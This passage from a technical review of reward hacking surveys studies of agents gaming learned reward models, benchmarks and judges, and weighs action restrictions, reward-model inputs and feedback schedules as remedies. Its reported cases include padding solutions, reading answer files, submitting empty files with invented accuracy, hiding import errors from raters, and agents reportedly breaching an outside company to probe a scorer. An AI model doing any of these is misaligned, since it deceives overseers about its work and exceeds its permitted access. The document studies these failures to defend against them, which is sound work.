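Developers determine a language model's action space by deciding what form its answers may take, even though the model chooses from the same vocabulary at every step. A reward model that works well on one form may fail on another.

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to solve mathematics problems, using rewards from a learned reward model. The reward model reads a solution and classifies its answer as correct or incorrect. In two of its three versions, it first evaluates each step. Its training labels came from another language model rather than from people. That model checked each solution 16 times, and a majority vote determined the label for each step. Because the problems have known answers, the researchers could compare the reward with actual accuracy.

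When the answer could take any form, the policy learned to attempt the assigned problem and then append an unrelated one it could solve. The reward model judged the appended problem and gave the full reward of 1.0. The policy learned this within 50 to 100 steps when trained with either of the two reward-model versions that judge each step. Training with the version that gives only a final verdict went smoothly until about step 400 and then collapsed. Accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero in every case.

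The researchers then added a rule about format. A response had to contain exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer. The reward became

reward = f × v

where f is 1 if the format is valid and 0 otherwise, and v is 1 if the verdict is yes and 0 otherwise. With the rule in place, the best version of the reward model brought the policy to an average accuracy of 47.4% on six sets of test problems. The policy had started at 34.5%, and it reached 43.9% when a program rewarded it for matching the known answers.

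The rule stopped the policy from gaining reward by appending a second problem. It did not limit what the policy could write or fix the reward model, which would presumably still accept an appended problem if given one to judge.

Other exploits fitted inside the permitted format. One reward formula gave 40% of its weight to the share of steps that the reward model marked as correct:

reward = f × (0.4 × k/n + 0.6 × v)

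Here k is the number of steps marked correct and n is the total. The policy learned to pad its solutions with trivial steps. In one example, a problem that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later. If one step is wrong, this padding raises k/n from 18/19 to 38/39, or from about 0.947 to 0.974, without improving the mathematics. Under a different formula, which divided the credit for each step by the number of steps, the policy packed whole solutions into a single step. The format rule had limited what could follow an answer, but the policy still controlled how many steps came before it.

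This experiment comes close to a direct test of whether limiting behaviour reduces gaming under a learned reward model. The reward model stayed the same, and gaming collapsed once appended problems stopped earning reward. But the experiment imposed the limit through the reward, so it changed the score as well as the permitted behaviour. A cleaner test would train the same agent with several sets of actions against one frozen reward model fitted to human judgements. Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Pan and colleagues ran that test.

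### Tools and files

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 language models take improper shortcuts when they have a command line, a Python interpreter and permission to read and write files. The tasks included cleaning data, searching service logs, speeding up a program and rebuilding a damaged dataset. A program outside the agent's workspace recomputed the correct answers. Separate rules checked the log of the agent's commands for exploits, such as reading files that held answers, editing test code or inventing intermediate results.

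The benchmark involves no learned reward model and no training. It measures how often models already take shortcuts, which may not indicate how quickly they would learn to take them during training.

Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training, had a rate of 0.6%. All the models had the same tools, so the tools alone cannot explain these differences. R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning, while V3's relied mainly on example answers, though the two may differ in other ways.

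The smallest published rates deserve caution. Several are below 1%, but Thaman ran ten instances of each task family per model. Even if each of the six steps in an instance counts separately, a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7% for that family.

In one task, the agent had to find certain request IDs in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 listed the folder's contents, found an index file that the task never mentioned, and copied the IDs from it in two calls. The benchmark counts this as an exploit, although the answer was correct and a user who only wanted the IDs might be pleased. R1-Zero's exploit in another task was less defensible. Asked to train a model and report its accuracy, it read the submission checker, found that the checker never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented figures.

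Models took shortcuts more often when tasks were harder to solve honestly. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, with more data, more decoys and tighter limits on time and memory, but kept the same opportunities for exploits. The median honest solution rose from 12 tool calls to 23. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero. A developer who tests an agent's tools only on easy tasks may underestimate the risk of exploits.

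*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in text versions of games such as Wordle and Tower of Hanoi. The researchers added file commands to the ordinary moves and planted four opportunities to cheat among the files: the solution, source code with an exploitable bug, the opponent's private instructions, and a file whose contents the software inserts into the opponent's prompt. Because they knew what they had planted, a program could detect each exploit without a human or model judge.

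Most of the five models tested cheated more when the games were made harder by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, adding disks to Tower of Hanoi and scrambling a sliding puzzle more thoroughly. Hiding the solution among other folders, and finally encrypting it, made cheating rarer. Two of the models read the solution every time when the prompt gave its location and never when they had to search for it. Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it.

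A wider comparison covered 12 models and 21 games, in runs of three games each. On average, the models exploited a planted bug in 34.8% of runs, read the opponent's instructions in 17.5%, read a solution file in 12.7% and tampered with the opponent's prompt in 3.8%. In the two-player games, being able to read a file led to much more cheating than being able to write to one. Some of this behaviour may be innocent, since the standard prompts told the models they had access to files and did not forbid them to look. Roth and colleagues accept that a model might open a file out of curiosity or trigger a bug by accident.

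The planted bugs also suggest that removing tools would not prevent all cheating. An agent without file access could not read the solution, but it could still find the bug in Tower of Hanoi by accident, because the game's ordinary interface lets a player put a larger disk on a smaller one. Roth and colleagues did not run the games without the file commands, so their results do not show how much cheating would remain.

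The agent may also be able to do more than its developers meant to allow. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on cybersecurity tasks reached outside systems and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. The case therefore involved an evaluation score rather than one from a learned reward model.

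### Longer tasks

A longer task gives an agent more chances to take a shortcut, even if nothing else changes. If the agent has a 1.7% chance of taking a shortcut at each step, its chance of taking at least one is 3.4% over two steps, 8.2% over five and 11.3% over seven.

Thaman linked tasks into chains of up to seven steps, in which later steps need the output of earlier ones. Exploit rates were low for one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped to an average of 8.1% at five, and then levelled off. A constant risk per step would give a smooth rise, so length alone does not explain the jump. Thaman points out that the agent can check its own work on the first four steps, but in every family the grader checks the fifth against data the agent cannot see. Chains of five or more steps therefore also included a different kind of work. Each model attempted only five chains of each length.

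A long episode also lets an agent reuse what it has discovered. Roth and colleagues had three models each complete 20 runs of ten consecutive Wordle games, with the earlier games in each run still in memory. The models often played several games before they first read the solution file, and after that they almost always read it again. Looking up the answers takes very little effort once the agent knows where they are, which is a plainer explanation than the researchers' description of hacking as "addictive". Some runs may also have been more prone to cheating from the start, which would produce the same pattern.

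The models' parameters did not change during these games, so clearing the memory between games would erase the discovery, along with any legitimate lessons. Clearing the memory would not work after reinforcement learning, which builds a successful exploit into the policy.

### Forbidding exploits or listing what is allowed

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tried forbidding exploits as they appeared in simulated systems of rules, such as those for airline tickets and drug patents. A language model wrote plans for getting a high score under the rules, and a second model worked out what each plan would achieve and scored it by a written rubric. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the software added a written rule against it, and later plans that broke that rule earned nothing.

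The researchers extended training to 100 rounds in five of these systems. The best scores came early in most of them, but new loopholes kept accumulating to the end. Later plans often scored lower, so the bans may have done some good, but many of those plans kept the same trick and reworded it to comply with the latest rule. Multiplying the penalties in the score by 20 delayed the first successful loophole, but the model still found most of the loopholes that regulators had closed in real life.

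The score came from a simulator with a written rubric, so these results don't show how quickly a reward model trained on human judgements would run out of exploitable mistakes. They do illustrate a weakness of bans written in words. A rule against "deleting contract amendments" might not cover moving an amendment to another folder or replacing its text with a blank page, whereas making the folder read-only in software prevents all three.

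Developers can also list what the agent may do. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for simulated robot tasks in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*. They took existing human demonstrations of opening a door, hammering a nail, twirling a pen and moving a ball, cut them into short sequences of movement, and trained a network to compress these into a fixed menu. The agent could then choose only from the menu. With a menu of 16 five-step sequences, for example, the agent would have 16 choices for its next five steps, compared with 100,000 if it could pick from ten options at each step.

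Guo and colleagues report that restricted agents succeeded more often than unrestricted ones and moved more like people. A smaller action space can therefore make an agent more useful, perhaps because the agent doesn't have to search through movements that no person would make. The researchers did not measure gaming, and an agent could still combine acceptable movements into unacceptable behavior. The restriction also rules out good movements that no demonstrator thought of. For example, a Go program limited to the moves people would choose would probably not have played AlphaGo's 37th move.

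### What a restriction costs

Thaman's benchmark provides some of the few figures on how safeguards affect both exploits and task success. In a hardened version, Thaman removed files that could give away answers and made the task folder read-only, so that agents could write only to separate folders for output and scratch work. The other changes protected the grader, randomised file names or codes, and checked that the agent had carried out each step. With all four changes, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The success rate went from 83.2% to 82.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

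Reduced file access is the change that most directly limits the agent's actions. On its own, it lowered the exploit rate from 6.5% to 4.1%, but Thaman gives no success rate for that condition. Protecting the grader alone lowered the exploit rate to 3.8%, checking each step to 4.4% and randomisation to 5.2%. These reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, more than the original rate, so some exploits must be preventable by more than one of the changes.

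The hardening did little to hinder honest solutions because they did not need the missing files. The office assistant could work under a similar policy, with the contracts in a read-only folder and a separate folder for its reports. It could then no longer delete the amendment, but it could still do almost all of its work, since answering questions about a contract doesn't require deleting it. It could also still invent clause 14.2. To prevent that, the developers could have the assistant select a clause by number and let ordinary software paste in the text. The assistant could not then quote from documents that the software can't divide into clauses, such as poor scans.

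Restrictions cost more when honest work needs the action. Suppose an action helps in a share u of tasks and saves g minutes each time, while the agent misuses it in a share h of tasks and each misuse costs l minutes. Removing the action is worthwhile if

h × l > u × g

For example, deleting files might help the assistant in 1 task in 200 and save five minutes each time, an average gain of 0.025 minutes per task. If it misuses deletion in 1 task in 2,000 and each misuse takes ten hours to fix, the average loss is 0.3 minutes per task. The loss is twelve times the gain, so the developers should remove the assistant's ability to delete files. But if reading files saves 20 minutes on every task, that ability is worth keeping even if 1 task in 100 leads to a ten-hour loss, which averages six minutes per task.

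A developer can also make an action coarser instead of removing it. The assistant might be able to change a date in a named field but not edit the rest of a document. In the traffic experiment, coarser control left the proxy reward about the same and improved the true reward. In other settings, losing precision would do harm. For instance, a car that can brake only gently or very hard may be unable to keep a safe distance.

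Gating keeps the action but requires a person's approval each time. Suppose a manager takes one minute to check each deletion and stops 80% of the misuses. Checking then takes 0.0055 minutes per task, and the misuses that get through waste another 0.06, for a total of about 0.066. That is much less than the 0.3 minutes lost when deletion is unrestricted, but more than the 0.025 minutes lost by removing it. With these numbers, gating is better than removal only if the manager stops more than about 93% of misuses.

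A busy manager might not reach that level. If the request reads "Remove conflicting duplicate?", the manager may approve it without opening the file, much as evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment accepted wrong answers that came with persuasive arguments. Showing the manager both documents would catch more misuses but take longer. Requiring approval for every file operation would also create many more requests, and people who approve hundreds of harmless requests are likely to stop reading them.

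The rate of misuse, h, is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because training can change it quickly. Rahman and colleagues' policy went from solving problems to appending irrelevant ones within 100 training steps under two of their reward models. A developer who finds almost no misuse before training may therefore keep an action that the agent later learns to exploit.

The assistant's restrictions can differ between training and deployment. The developers could withhold the deletion tool until after training, so that training cannot reinforce its misuse, and then add it behind a gate. Without practice, the assistant would probably use the tool less skilfully at first.

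## Deciding what the reward model sees

Once a developer has decided what the office assistant may do, someone must decide what evidence its score will depend on. The reward model could read only the final report, or also the folder, a log of the assistant's actions and the results of its own checks. With too little evidence, good and bad behaviour can look identical. More evidence can help the reward model distinguish them, but it also adds features that merely accompany good behaviour and inputs that the agent may be able to alter.

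### When different behaviours look the same

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the comparison method of Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators could not easily judge depth from the video, and the researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene. More comparisons of the original video would probably have helped little, because a hand around the object looked much the same as a hand in front of it.

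Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a theory of this problem, which they call partial observability. Several courses of events can produce the same observation, so the evaluator has to guess which one took place. In their model, the evaluator values an observation at the average worth of the events that could explain it, weighted by how likely each one seems:

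apparent value of o = sum over s of B(s | o) × G(s)

Here o is what the evaluator sees, s is a course of events that might have produced it, G(s) is the true value of s, and B(s | o) is the probability the evaluator gives to s after seeing o. If the same events always produce the same observation, standard training with unlimited comparisons favours the policy with the highest average apparent value, whatever its true value.

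Suppose the office assistant can import a batch of scanned contracts, a job that sometimes fails and leaves damaged files in the folder. The rater sees only a log. A normal import records either a success or an error. The assistant can also run the import with error messages switched off, so a success still appears in the log but a failure leaves it blank. The log is also blank if the assistant never attempts the import. A rater who sees a blank log thinks there is a 20% chance that the import failed.

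| What happens | True value | What the log shows | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The import succeeds | 10 | Success | 10 |
| The import fails and the log records it | −5 | Error | −5 |
| The import fails and the assistant hides it | −7 | Nothing | −1.4 |
| The assistant doesn't try | 0 | Nothing | −1.4 |

A hidden failure is worth less than a logged one because people take longer to notice and repair it. If 70% of imports succeed, the true and apparent values both average 5.5 with normal logging. Hiding errors lowers the true value to 4.9 but raises the apparent value to about 6.6, so training favours hiding them.

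Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows it, relative to a reference policy, if it increases both the evaluator's average overestimate of the outcome and the apparent value. The definition does not require intent to deceive. The opposite logging convention, where a blank log normally means success, also has a loophole, because the assistant can earn credit from a trusting rater by doing nothing.

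A more suspicious rater can remove the incentive to hide errors. In the table's example, hiding them no longer increases the expected reward once the rater thinks that a blank log conceals a failure more than about 71% of the time. But suspicion can also push the assistant to attempt imports it should leave alone. Suppose the next batch is so badly scanned that only 30% of imports would succeed. Attempting the import is then worth −0.5 on average, and leaving the batch alone, which also produces a blank log, is worth 0. A rater who is 90% sure that a blank log hides a failure scores such a log at −6.3, so the assistant learns to attempt the import with full logging to avoid suspicion.

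In this second failure, called overjustification, the agent reduces the evaluator's average underestimate of its work but lowers the true value, both relative to a reference policy. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that if a policy looks best but isn't, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to a truly best policy that doesn't look best.

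One possible remedy is to fit the reward model in a way that accounts for what the evaluator could not see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small settings with simulated evaluators whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard training found the best policy in none of them, and the corrected version found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the comparisons did not contain enough information to determine the right answer. A successful installation there leaves the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages, so the reward model cannot learn a separate value for each case from the evaluator's choices. The method also needs an accurate account of what the evaluator believes, which would be hard to obtain for a rater looking at a folder of contracts. Giving the rater an error log that the assistant cannot switch off is much simpler,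 where developers can do so.

### Missing and distracting features

A reward model can lack information even when the people who judged the behaviour had it. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues studied this with simulated robots, including one that feeds a person with a spoon. A program generated the preferences from a known reward formula, so the researchers could compare each robot's score from the learned reward model with its true performance.

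With a reward model that received every relevant feature, the feeding robot succeeded in 97.3% of attempts. When the reward model lacked information about the food, success fell to 4.0%. The robot still brought the spoon to the person's mouth, but it spilled the food on the way. The robot didn't need the missing information itself, since it succeeded 99.0% of the time when trained directly on the true reward with the same limited observations. Developers can therefore decide separately what the agent and the reward model observe, and leaving out information that the agent doesn't need can still make the reward model fail badly.

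Giving the reward model all the relevant features did not always work either. In their main experiment, Tien and colleagues trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons and tested them on new pairs of trajectories. They then trained some robots on those reward models and others on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success of robot trained on the reward model | Success of robot trained on the true reward |
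|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The feeding robot did worse here than in the comparison about missing food, perhaps because the reward models differed in size. Feeding was the only task in which larger reward networks steadily helped. In another comparison, a larger network matched the true reward more closely on the training data but less closely on the behaviour that optimisation produced.

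The reaching robot was supposed to move its fingertip to a target, but it folded its arm and spun. In the training data, faster joint movement was slightly correlated with higher reward, although speed itself was not rewarded. The reward model therefore gave speed a small positive weight, which produced a large score when the new robot spun much faster than any robot in the training data. On average, the reward model gave the spinning robot 45.0 and the competent robot 3.4, so the failure was in the score and not in how well the robot had learned to raise it.

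*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of mistake reward confusion. Removing distractors such as joint speed greatly improved the reaching robot, and its performance fell almost linearly as the researchers left more in. Removing them did little for the feeding robot, because its reward model had learned to use a needed feature incorrectly. Most training examples approached the person's mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to reward a lower position reading rather than a shorter distance. Both fall as the spoon approaches the mouth from the front, but if the spoon continues past the mouth, the distance grows while the position reading keeps falling. The robot learned to move the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it.

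The scratching robot's reward model already received the positions and forces that determine whether the robot has scratched the itch, but it did not learn to combine them. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added a single feature indicating a successful scratch. Unlike joint speed, which was only correlated with success, this feature measured it directly.

### How small changes add up

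The spinning robot exploited one feature by pushing it to an extreme. An agent can also change many features slightly. Consider a reward model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose each weight has a size of 0.1 and the agent can change each input by 0.1. Each change then moves the score by 0.01. If the agent makes every change in the direction that raises the score, 100 inputs raise it by 1 and 10,000 inputs raise it by 100. Changes in random directions would mostly cancel, typically moving the score by 0.1 for 100 inputs and 1 for 10,000. A developer who tested the 10,000-input reward model with random noise could therefore conclude that it was a hundred times more stable than it would be against an agent trained to raise its score.

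As Leike and colleagues noted, an agent can change only the inputs that its actions affect. The danger therefore depends on the overlap between what the agent can change and what the reward model reads. Suppose the reward model reads 10,000 inputs, each of which can raise the score by at most 0.01. An agent that can influence 200 of them can raise the score by at most 2. A new tool that lets it influence 5,000 raises that limit to 50 without any change to the reward model. Showing the reward model more of what the agent can already alter also raises the limit.

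These figures are upper limits for a simple linear model. Real reward models are not linear, and a single action often changes many inputs at once, with effects that may partly cancel.

### Robots judged from camera images

Developers increasingly train robots with reward models that read camera images, which contain thousands of inputs. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated robot the task of opening the middle drawer of a cabinet. A learned reward model called Robometer predicted the probability of success from the instruction and eight images from each attempt.

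Training against Robometer raised the robot's success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%. It also raised failures from opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's record of whether the robot completed the task raised success by 13.9 points and changed wrong-drawer failures by 1.6 points, within the margin of error. Robometer would have seemed to work well to someone who tracked only the success rate.

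Robometer also passed an ordinary accuracy test. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher about 85% of the time. But in most failures the robot made little progress, which was easy to recognise. When the robot had instead failed by opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, little better than chance. A robot that opened the wrong drawer therefore received much more reward than one that did hardly anything, and training made low-progress failures rarer while making both successes and wrong-drawer failures more common.

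The effect also appeared on a physical robot arm. In 120 trials per condition, the robot opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time before this training, 24.2% after training with Robometer, and 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

The original images probably contained enough information to tell the drawers apart, and the repair removed some of it. Luo and colleagues redrew the images of each attempt, putting every object the instruction did not name back in its starting position, and gave the redrawn images to Robometer. An attempt that opened the wrong drawer now looked like one that had achieved nothing. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on the simulator's record. On the physical arm, the wrong-drawer rate was 10.8%.

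After this repair, the reward model is never shown other objects moving, so it cannot penalise a robot for disturbing them. That was still an improvement in this experiment, because Robometer had been rewarding such movements. Redrawing a scene is also harder in an ordinary kitchen than in a simulator, where software tracks the position of every object.

Other tests found plainer mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Google's robotics model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel, although the robot had not clearly placed it on the towel. The model gave only 2 out of 5 to an attempt that opened a drawer successfully. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) used a general vision-language model, which reads both images and text, to reward a robot for assembling a nut. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot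 never completed the task. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that such models can also score the same attempt differently when only the wording of the instruction changes.

### Judges that inspect the computer

Judging agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing poses a similar problem, since the judge usually sees only screenshots. Many of these judges are general language models that follow written instructions, so their errors may differ from those of a reward model trained on human comparisons.

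Judges can miss evidence that lies outside the few screenshots they receive. *OSReward* (2026) tested eight judges on attempts at desktop tasks and found that 88% of their errors were false positives. On attempts longer than 16 steps, the false-positive rate rose from 0.20 to 0.37 and accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.57. The last five screenshots were not enough to confirm that the agent had finished a long task.

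But showing every screenshot can bury the useful ones. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes what evidence three judges of web tasks use. WebVoyager's judge reads up to 30 screenshots by default and the agent's final answer, but not its full list of actions. WebJudge reads the actions and a few selected screenshots but leaves out the final answer, because the agent may have made it up. The paper's own Universal Verifier reads the actions, screenshots and final answer. It first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. If the screenshots contradict the agent's claims, it goes by the screenshots.

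The Universal Verifier had a false-positive rate of 1% to 8%, compared with at least 22% for WebJudge and at least 45% for WebVoyager's judge. Rosset and colleagues attribute the improvement to their combined design choices, and the three systems also use different language models, so the result does not isolate the effect of more evidence. One of those design choices is a separate pass through the attempt to look for harmful side effects that nobody requested, such as buying a warranty along with a product. A similar pass might notice that the office assistant deleted an amendment when a manager had only asked a question.

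Some judges collect evidence themselves. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses its title as the name for a judge that runs explicit checks, such as opening a file or examining a program's state, and bases its verdict on the results. In an example from *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), a user asked an agent to turn off notifications on an Ubuntu computer. The judge found no decisive evidence in the agent's screenshots, so it opened the desktop, ran several commands to read the system settings, and established that the agent had failed. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) credits this method with raising accuracy on a set of desktop tasks from 84.7% to 92.9%. Across several kinds of task, *AJ-Bench* (2026) found that judges with tools and access to the environment had F1 scores 0.13 higher on average than judges that only read text. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a judge accepts failures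 or rejects successes.

These scores measure how well judges match known outcomes, not how well they would perform after an agent had trained against them. Robometer also had a reassuring score, 85%, but training then made one of the distinctions it handled worst come up much more often.

A judge with access to the environment may still check the wrong thing. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) warns that a judge may look in the wrong place or accept an agent's convincing but false report, and that an agent can learn to exploit these errors. In the paper's system, one component investigates and proposes claims, and another checks each claim against its original source. A model can also invent evidence for a correct answer. In an experiment from *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model earned a high reward for a correct answer about a chart while making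 up the visual evidence.

A judge with tools can also disturb the evidence. In the notification example, the judge opened the wrong window and had to close it. A judge that completed a missing step while checking could make a failed attempt look successful. Two 2026 papers, both called *VeriCUA*, try to prevent this. The one on learning proactive verification sends a separate program to examine the environment and instructs it not to complete or repair the agent's task. The one on verification as exploration never writes to the environment it checks. It also gives no verdict on a requirement when the recording contains no evidence about it, so the agent isn't rewarded for a gap in the record. Checking each attempt takes tens of tool and model calls, about ten times as many as a judge that answers in one call.

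Tools can fail or give misleading results. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) uses software that tracks points through a video, but does not treat a track as proof that a robot touched an object. If a required tool fails, the system rejects the whole evaluation. If the judge carried on without its tools, an agent could learn to make them crash and get its reward from a weaker judge.

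### Choosing what to show

A developer can start with a known false positive and look for an observation that would distinguish it from an honest success. If the agent can write to that observation, it may be able to remove the difference. The office assistant's two known false positives are the report that quotes a forged clause 14.2 and the report written after the amendment was deleted.

| Evidence given to the reward model | Would it expose the forged clause? | Would it expose the deletion? | Can the assistant write to it? |
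|---|---|---|---|
| Final report | No | No | Yes |
| Assistant's own account of its work | Only if the account is honest | Only if the account is honest | Yes |
| Folder as it stands after the task | Yes | No | Yes, if it can edit files |
| File log kept by separate software | No | Yes | Only through the operations it performs |
| Copy of the folder saved before the task | Yes | Yes | No, if it is stored out of reach |

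Showing the reward model the folder as it stands after the task could do more harm than good. After the deletion, every remaining document supports the 30-day answer, and a reward model that looks for agreement between the report and the folder might score a report giving that answer above an honest one that mentions two conflicting documents. An assistant that can edit files could also add a note saying that the firm had withdrawn the amendment. More comparisons of final reports would do little to prevent this tampering.

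The saved copy exposes both false positives, because it contains the amendment and has no clause 14.2. It would not show whether the assistant had deleted an unrelated file, so the developers might add the file log. The log is safer than the assistant's own account, but the assistant still chooses the file names in it and could fill it with trivial operations. A short list of deleted and changed documents would contain less text that the assistant could influence, and fewer details that could distract the reward model, than the full log.

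Developers can also check which features the reward model responds to by changing one feature at a time. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for text, adding a behaviour to a low-scoring answer and removing it from a high-scoring one to see whether the scores change as expected. Here, developers could leave a report unchanged and add a deletion to the file list. If the score doesn't fall, the reward model receives the evidence but doesn't use it.

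That is likely if the original raters never opened the folder. Their comparisons would not show that deletions matter, and might even favour them, since a report with no conflict to explain is shorter and clearer. To learn what the new evidence means, the reward model needs judgements from people who have seen it.

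## Collecting human feedback on the new behaviour

If the developers add the office assistant's file log to the reward model's input, they need people to judge the assistant's work using that log. They can collect these judgements once, before training, or keep collecting them while the assistant learns. Training changes what an agent does, so judgements of its early behaviour can be a poor guide to its later behaviour.

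### One round of comparisons or many

Christiano and colleagues tested both options in 2017. In the standard version, the software kept choosing new clips for comparison as the agent learned. In the one-off version, every comparison came from the beginning of training. For this test, a program replaced the human raters and always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

The one-off version did badly. In Pong, a simple table-tennis game, it sometimes produced agents that avoided losing points but did not score any, which led to extremely long rallies of the same repeated shots. According to the researchers, a reward model trained only on early play captures only part of the true reward, and an agent that maximises that part can behave bizarrely. A beginner at Pong loses most rallies, so early clips probably contained many lost points and few winning shots.

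*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) reports a more serious failure. The researchers trained agents on nine Atari games using comparisons and recordings of expert play. After a successful run, they froze the reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. Having a finished reward model from the start should have made learning easier, but the new agent did not do significantly better in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games, the predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed.

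The frozen reward model had learned from clips of the first agent, so it could still be wrong about things that only the second agent did. Ibarz and colleagues also point to timing, since an agent can exploit a reward that arrives at slightly the wrong moment. Their reward models matched the true score better over 1,000 steps than over 25.

Ibarz and colleagues found that gaming persisted only when the reward model was frozen. When comparisons continued throughout training, exploits still appeared but did not last. The game score sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. Once an exploit became common, it appeared in the clips being compared, and new comparisons lowered its predicted reward.

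These experiments do test gaming, because the researchers trained agents against the reward models and then checked the agents against the true score. But nearly all the labels came from a program with access to that score, so exploits in the clips could not mislead it the way they might mislead a human rater.

### After the agent gains a new tool

Neither experiment gave an agent new actions partway through, but a new tool should cause the same problem more abruptly because the agent's behaviour can change as soon as it has the tool. Suppose the developers collected 5,000 comparisons before the office assistant could edit files. None of them involves a deletion, so the reward model has no basis for scoring one. New comparisons can restore the training data's coverage of what the assistant can do, but only if they include the new behaviour.

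Random sampling finds common exploits sooner than rare ones. With 500 new comparisons, raters see 1,000 attempts. If the assistant deletes an amendment in 1% of attempts, they will see about ten deletions. If it does so in one attempt in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that they will see none. Training makes a rewarded exploit more frequent until raters see it, so repeated feedback tends to correct an exploit after the agent has begun to use it regularly. To catch exploits earlier, developers can pick attempts for raters to compare that use the new tool or on which several reward models disagree.

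The feedback also has to arrive in time. When Ibarz and colleagues used human annotators, new labels came in about every six hours, and the agent took another 1.2 million steps in between. That was quick enough for Atari games, but Rahman and colleagues' language model learned to append an easier problem within 50 to 100 training steps. A developer would have to collect labels several times within that period to interrupt the change.

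Both Atari teams asked for fewer labels as training went on. In Ibarz and colleagues' schedule, the labelling rate falls to a tenth of its initial value by 45 million steps. Reducing the rate is sensible while an agent's behaviour is settling down, but a developer who adds a tool late in training should raise it again.

Labels for a complicated task can cost far more than labels for a game. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for a day's training cost about $25. A rater who has to open a folder and read a file log, instead of watching two short clips, might need ten minutes per comparison. At that rate, 5,000 comparisons would take 833 hours and cost about $6,000 at the same wage, or more if the task requires raters who can read contracts.

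### Demonstrations, and where to collect them

Raters can only compare what the agent already does, so if it never does the task well, they have no good attempt to choose. Ibarz and colleagues therefore began by training each agent to imitate an expert player. Without these demonstrations, comparisons led to no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. Across the nine games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

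The researchers also used the recordings to produce labels without asking anyone. They paired each clip of the agent's initial play with a clip of the expert and assumed that the expert's was better, which added 1,000 comparisons to the first 500. This helped in the three games where exploration is hardest but hurt in Breakout, where the expert did not use the best strategy, which is to send the ball behind the wall of bricks.

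These results show that demonstrations make training more efficient, but not that they make the reward model harder to exploit. The three games in which agents exploited a frozen reward model were among those where demonstrations helped most.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, explain mathematically how demonstrations and comparisons differ. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people choose without error. Preferring behaviour A to behaviour B then tells the learner that

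w · (features of A − features of B) ≥ 0

where w is the list of unknown weights and the dot means multiplying each weight by its feature difference and adding the results. Each such inequality rules out some possible weights. A comparison supplies one inequality. A demonstration supplies many, because the expert passed over every alternative action at every step.

In a small example with a budget of five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the possible weights most. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them most, because they can rank any two behaviours, including two bad ones. A lawyer who demonstrates the office assistant's job never deletes an amendment, so we can infer that deleting one is worse than what the lawyer did, but not whether it is worse than inventing a clause.

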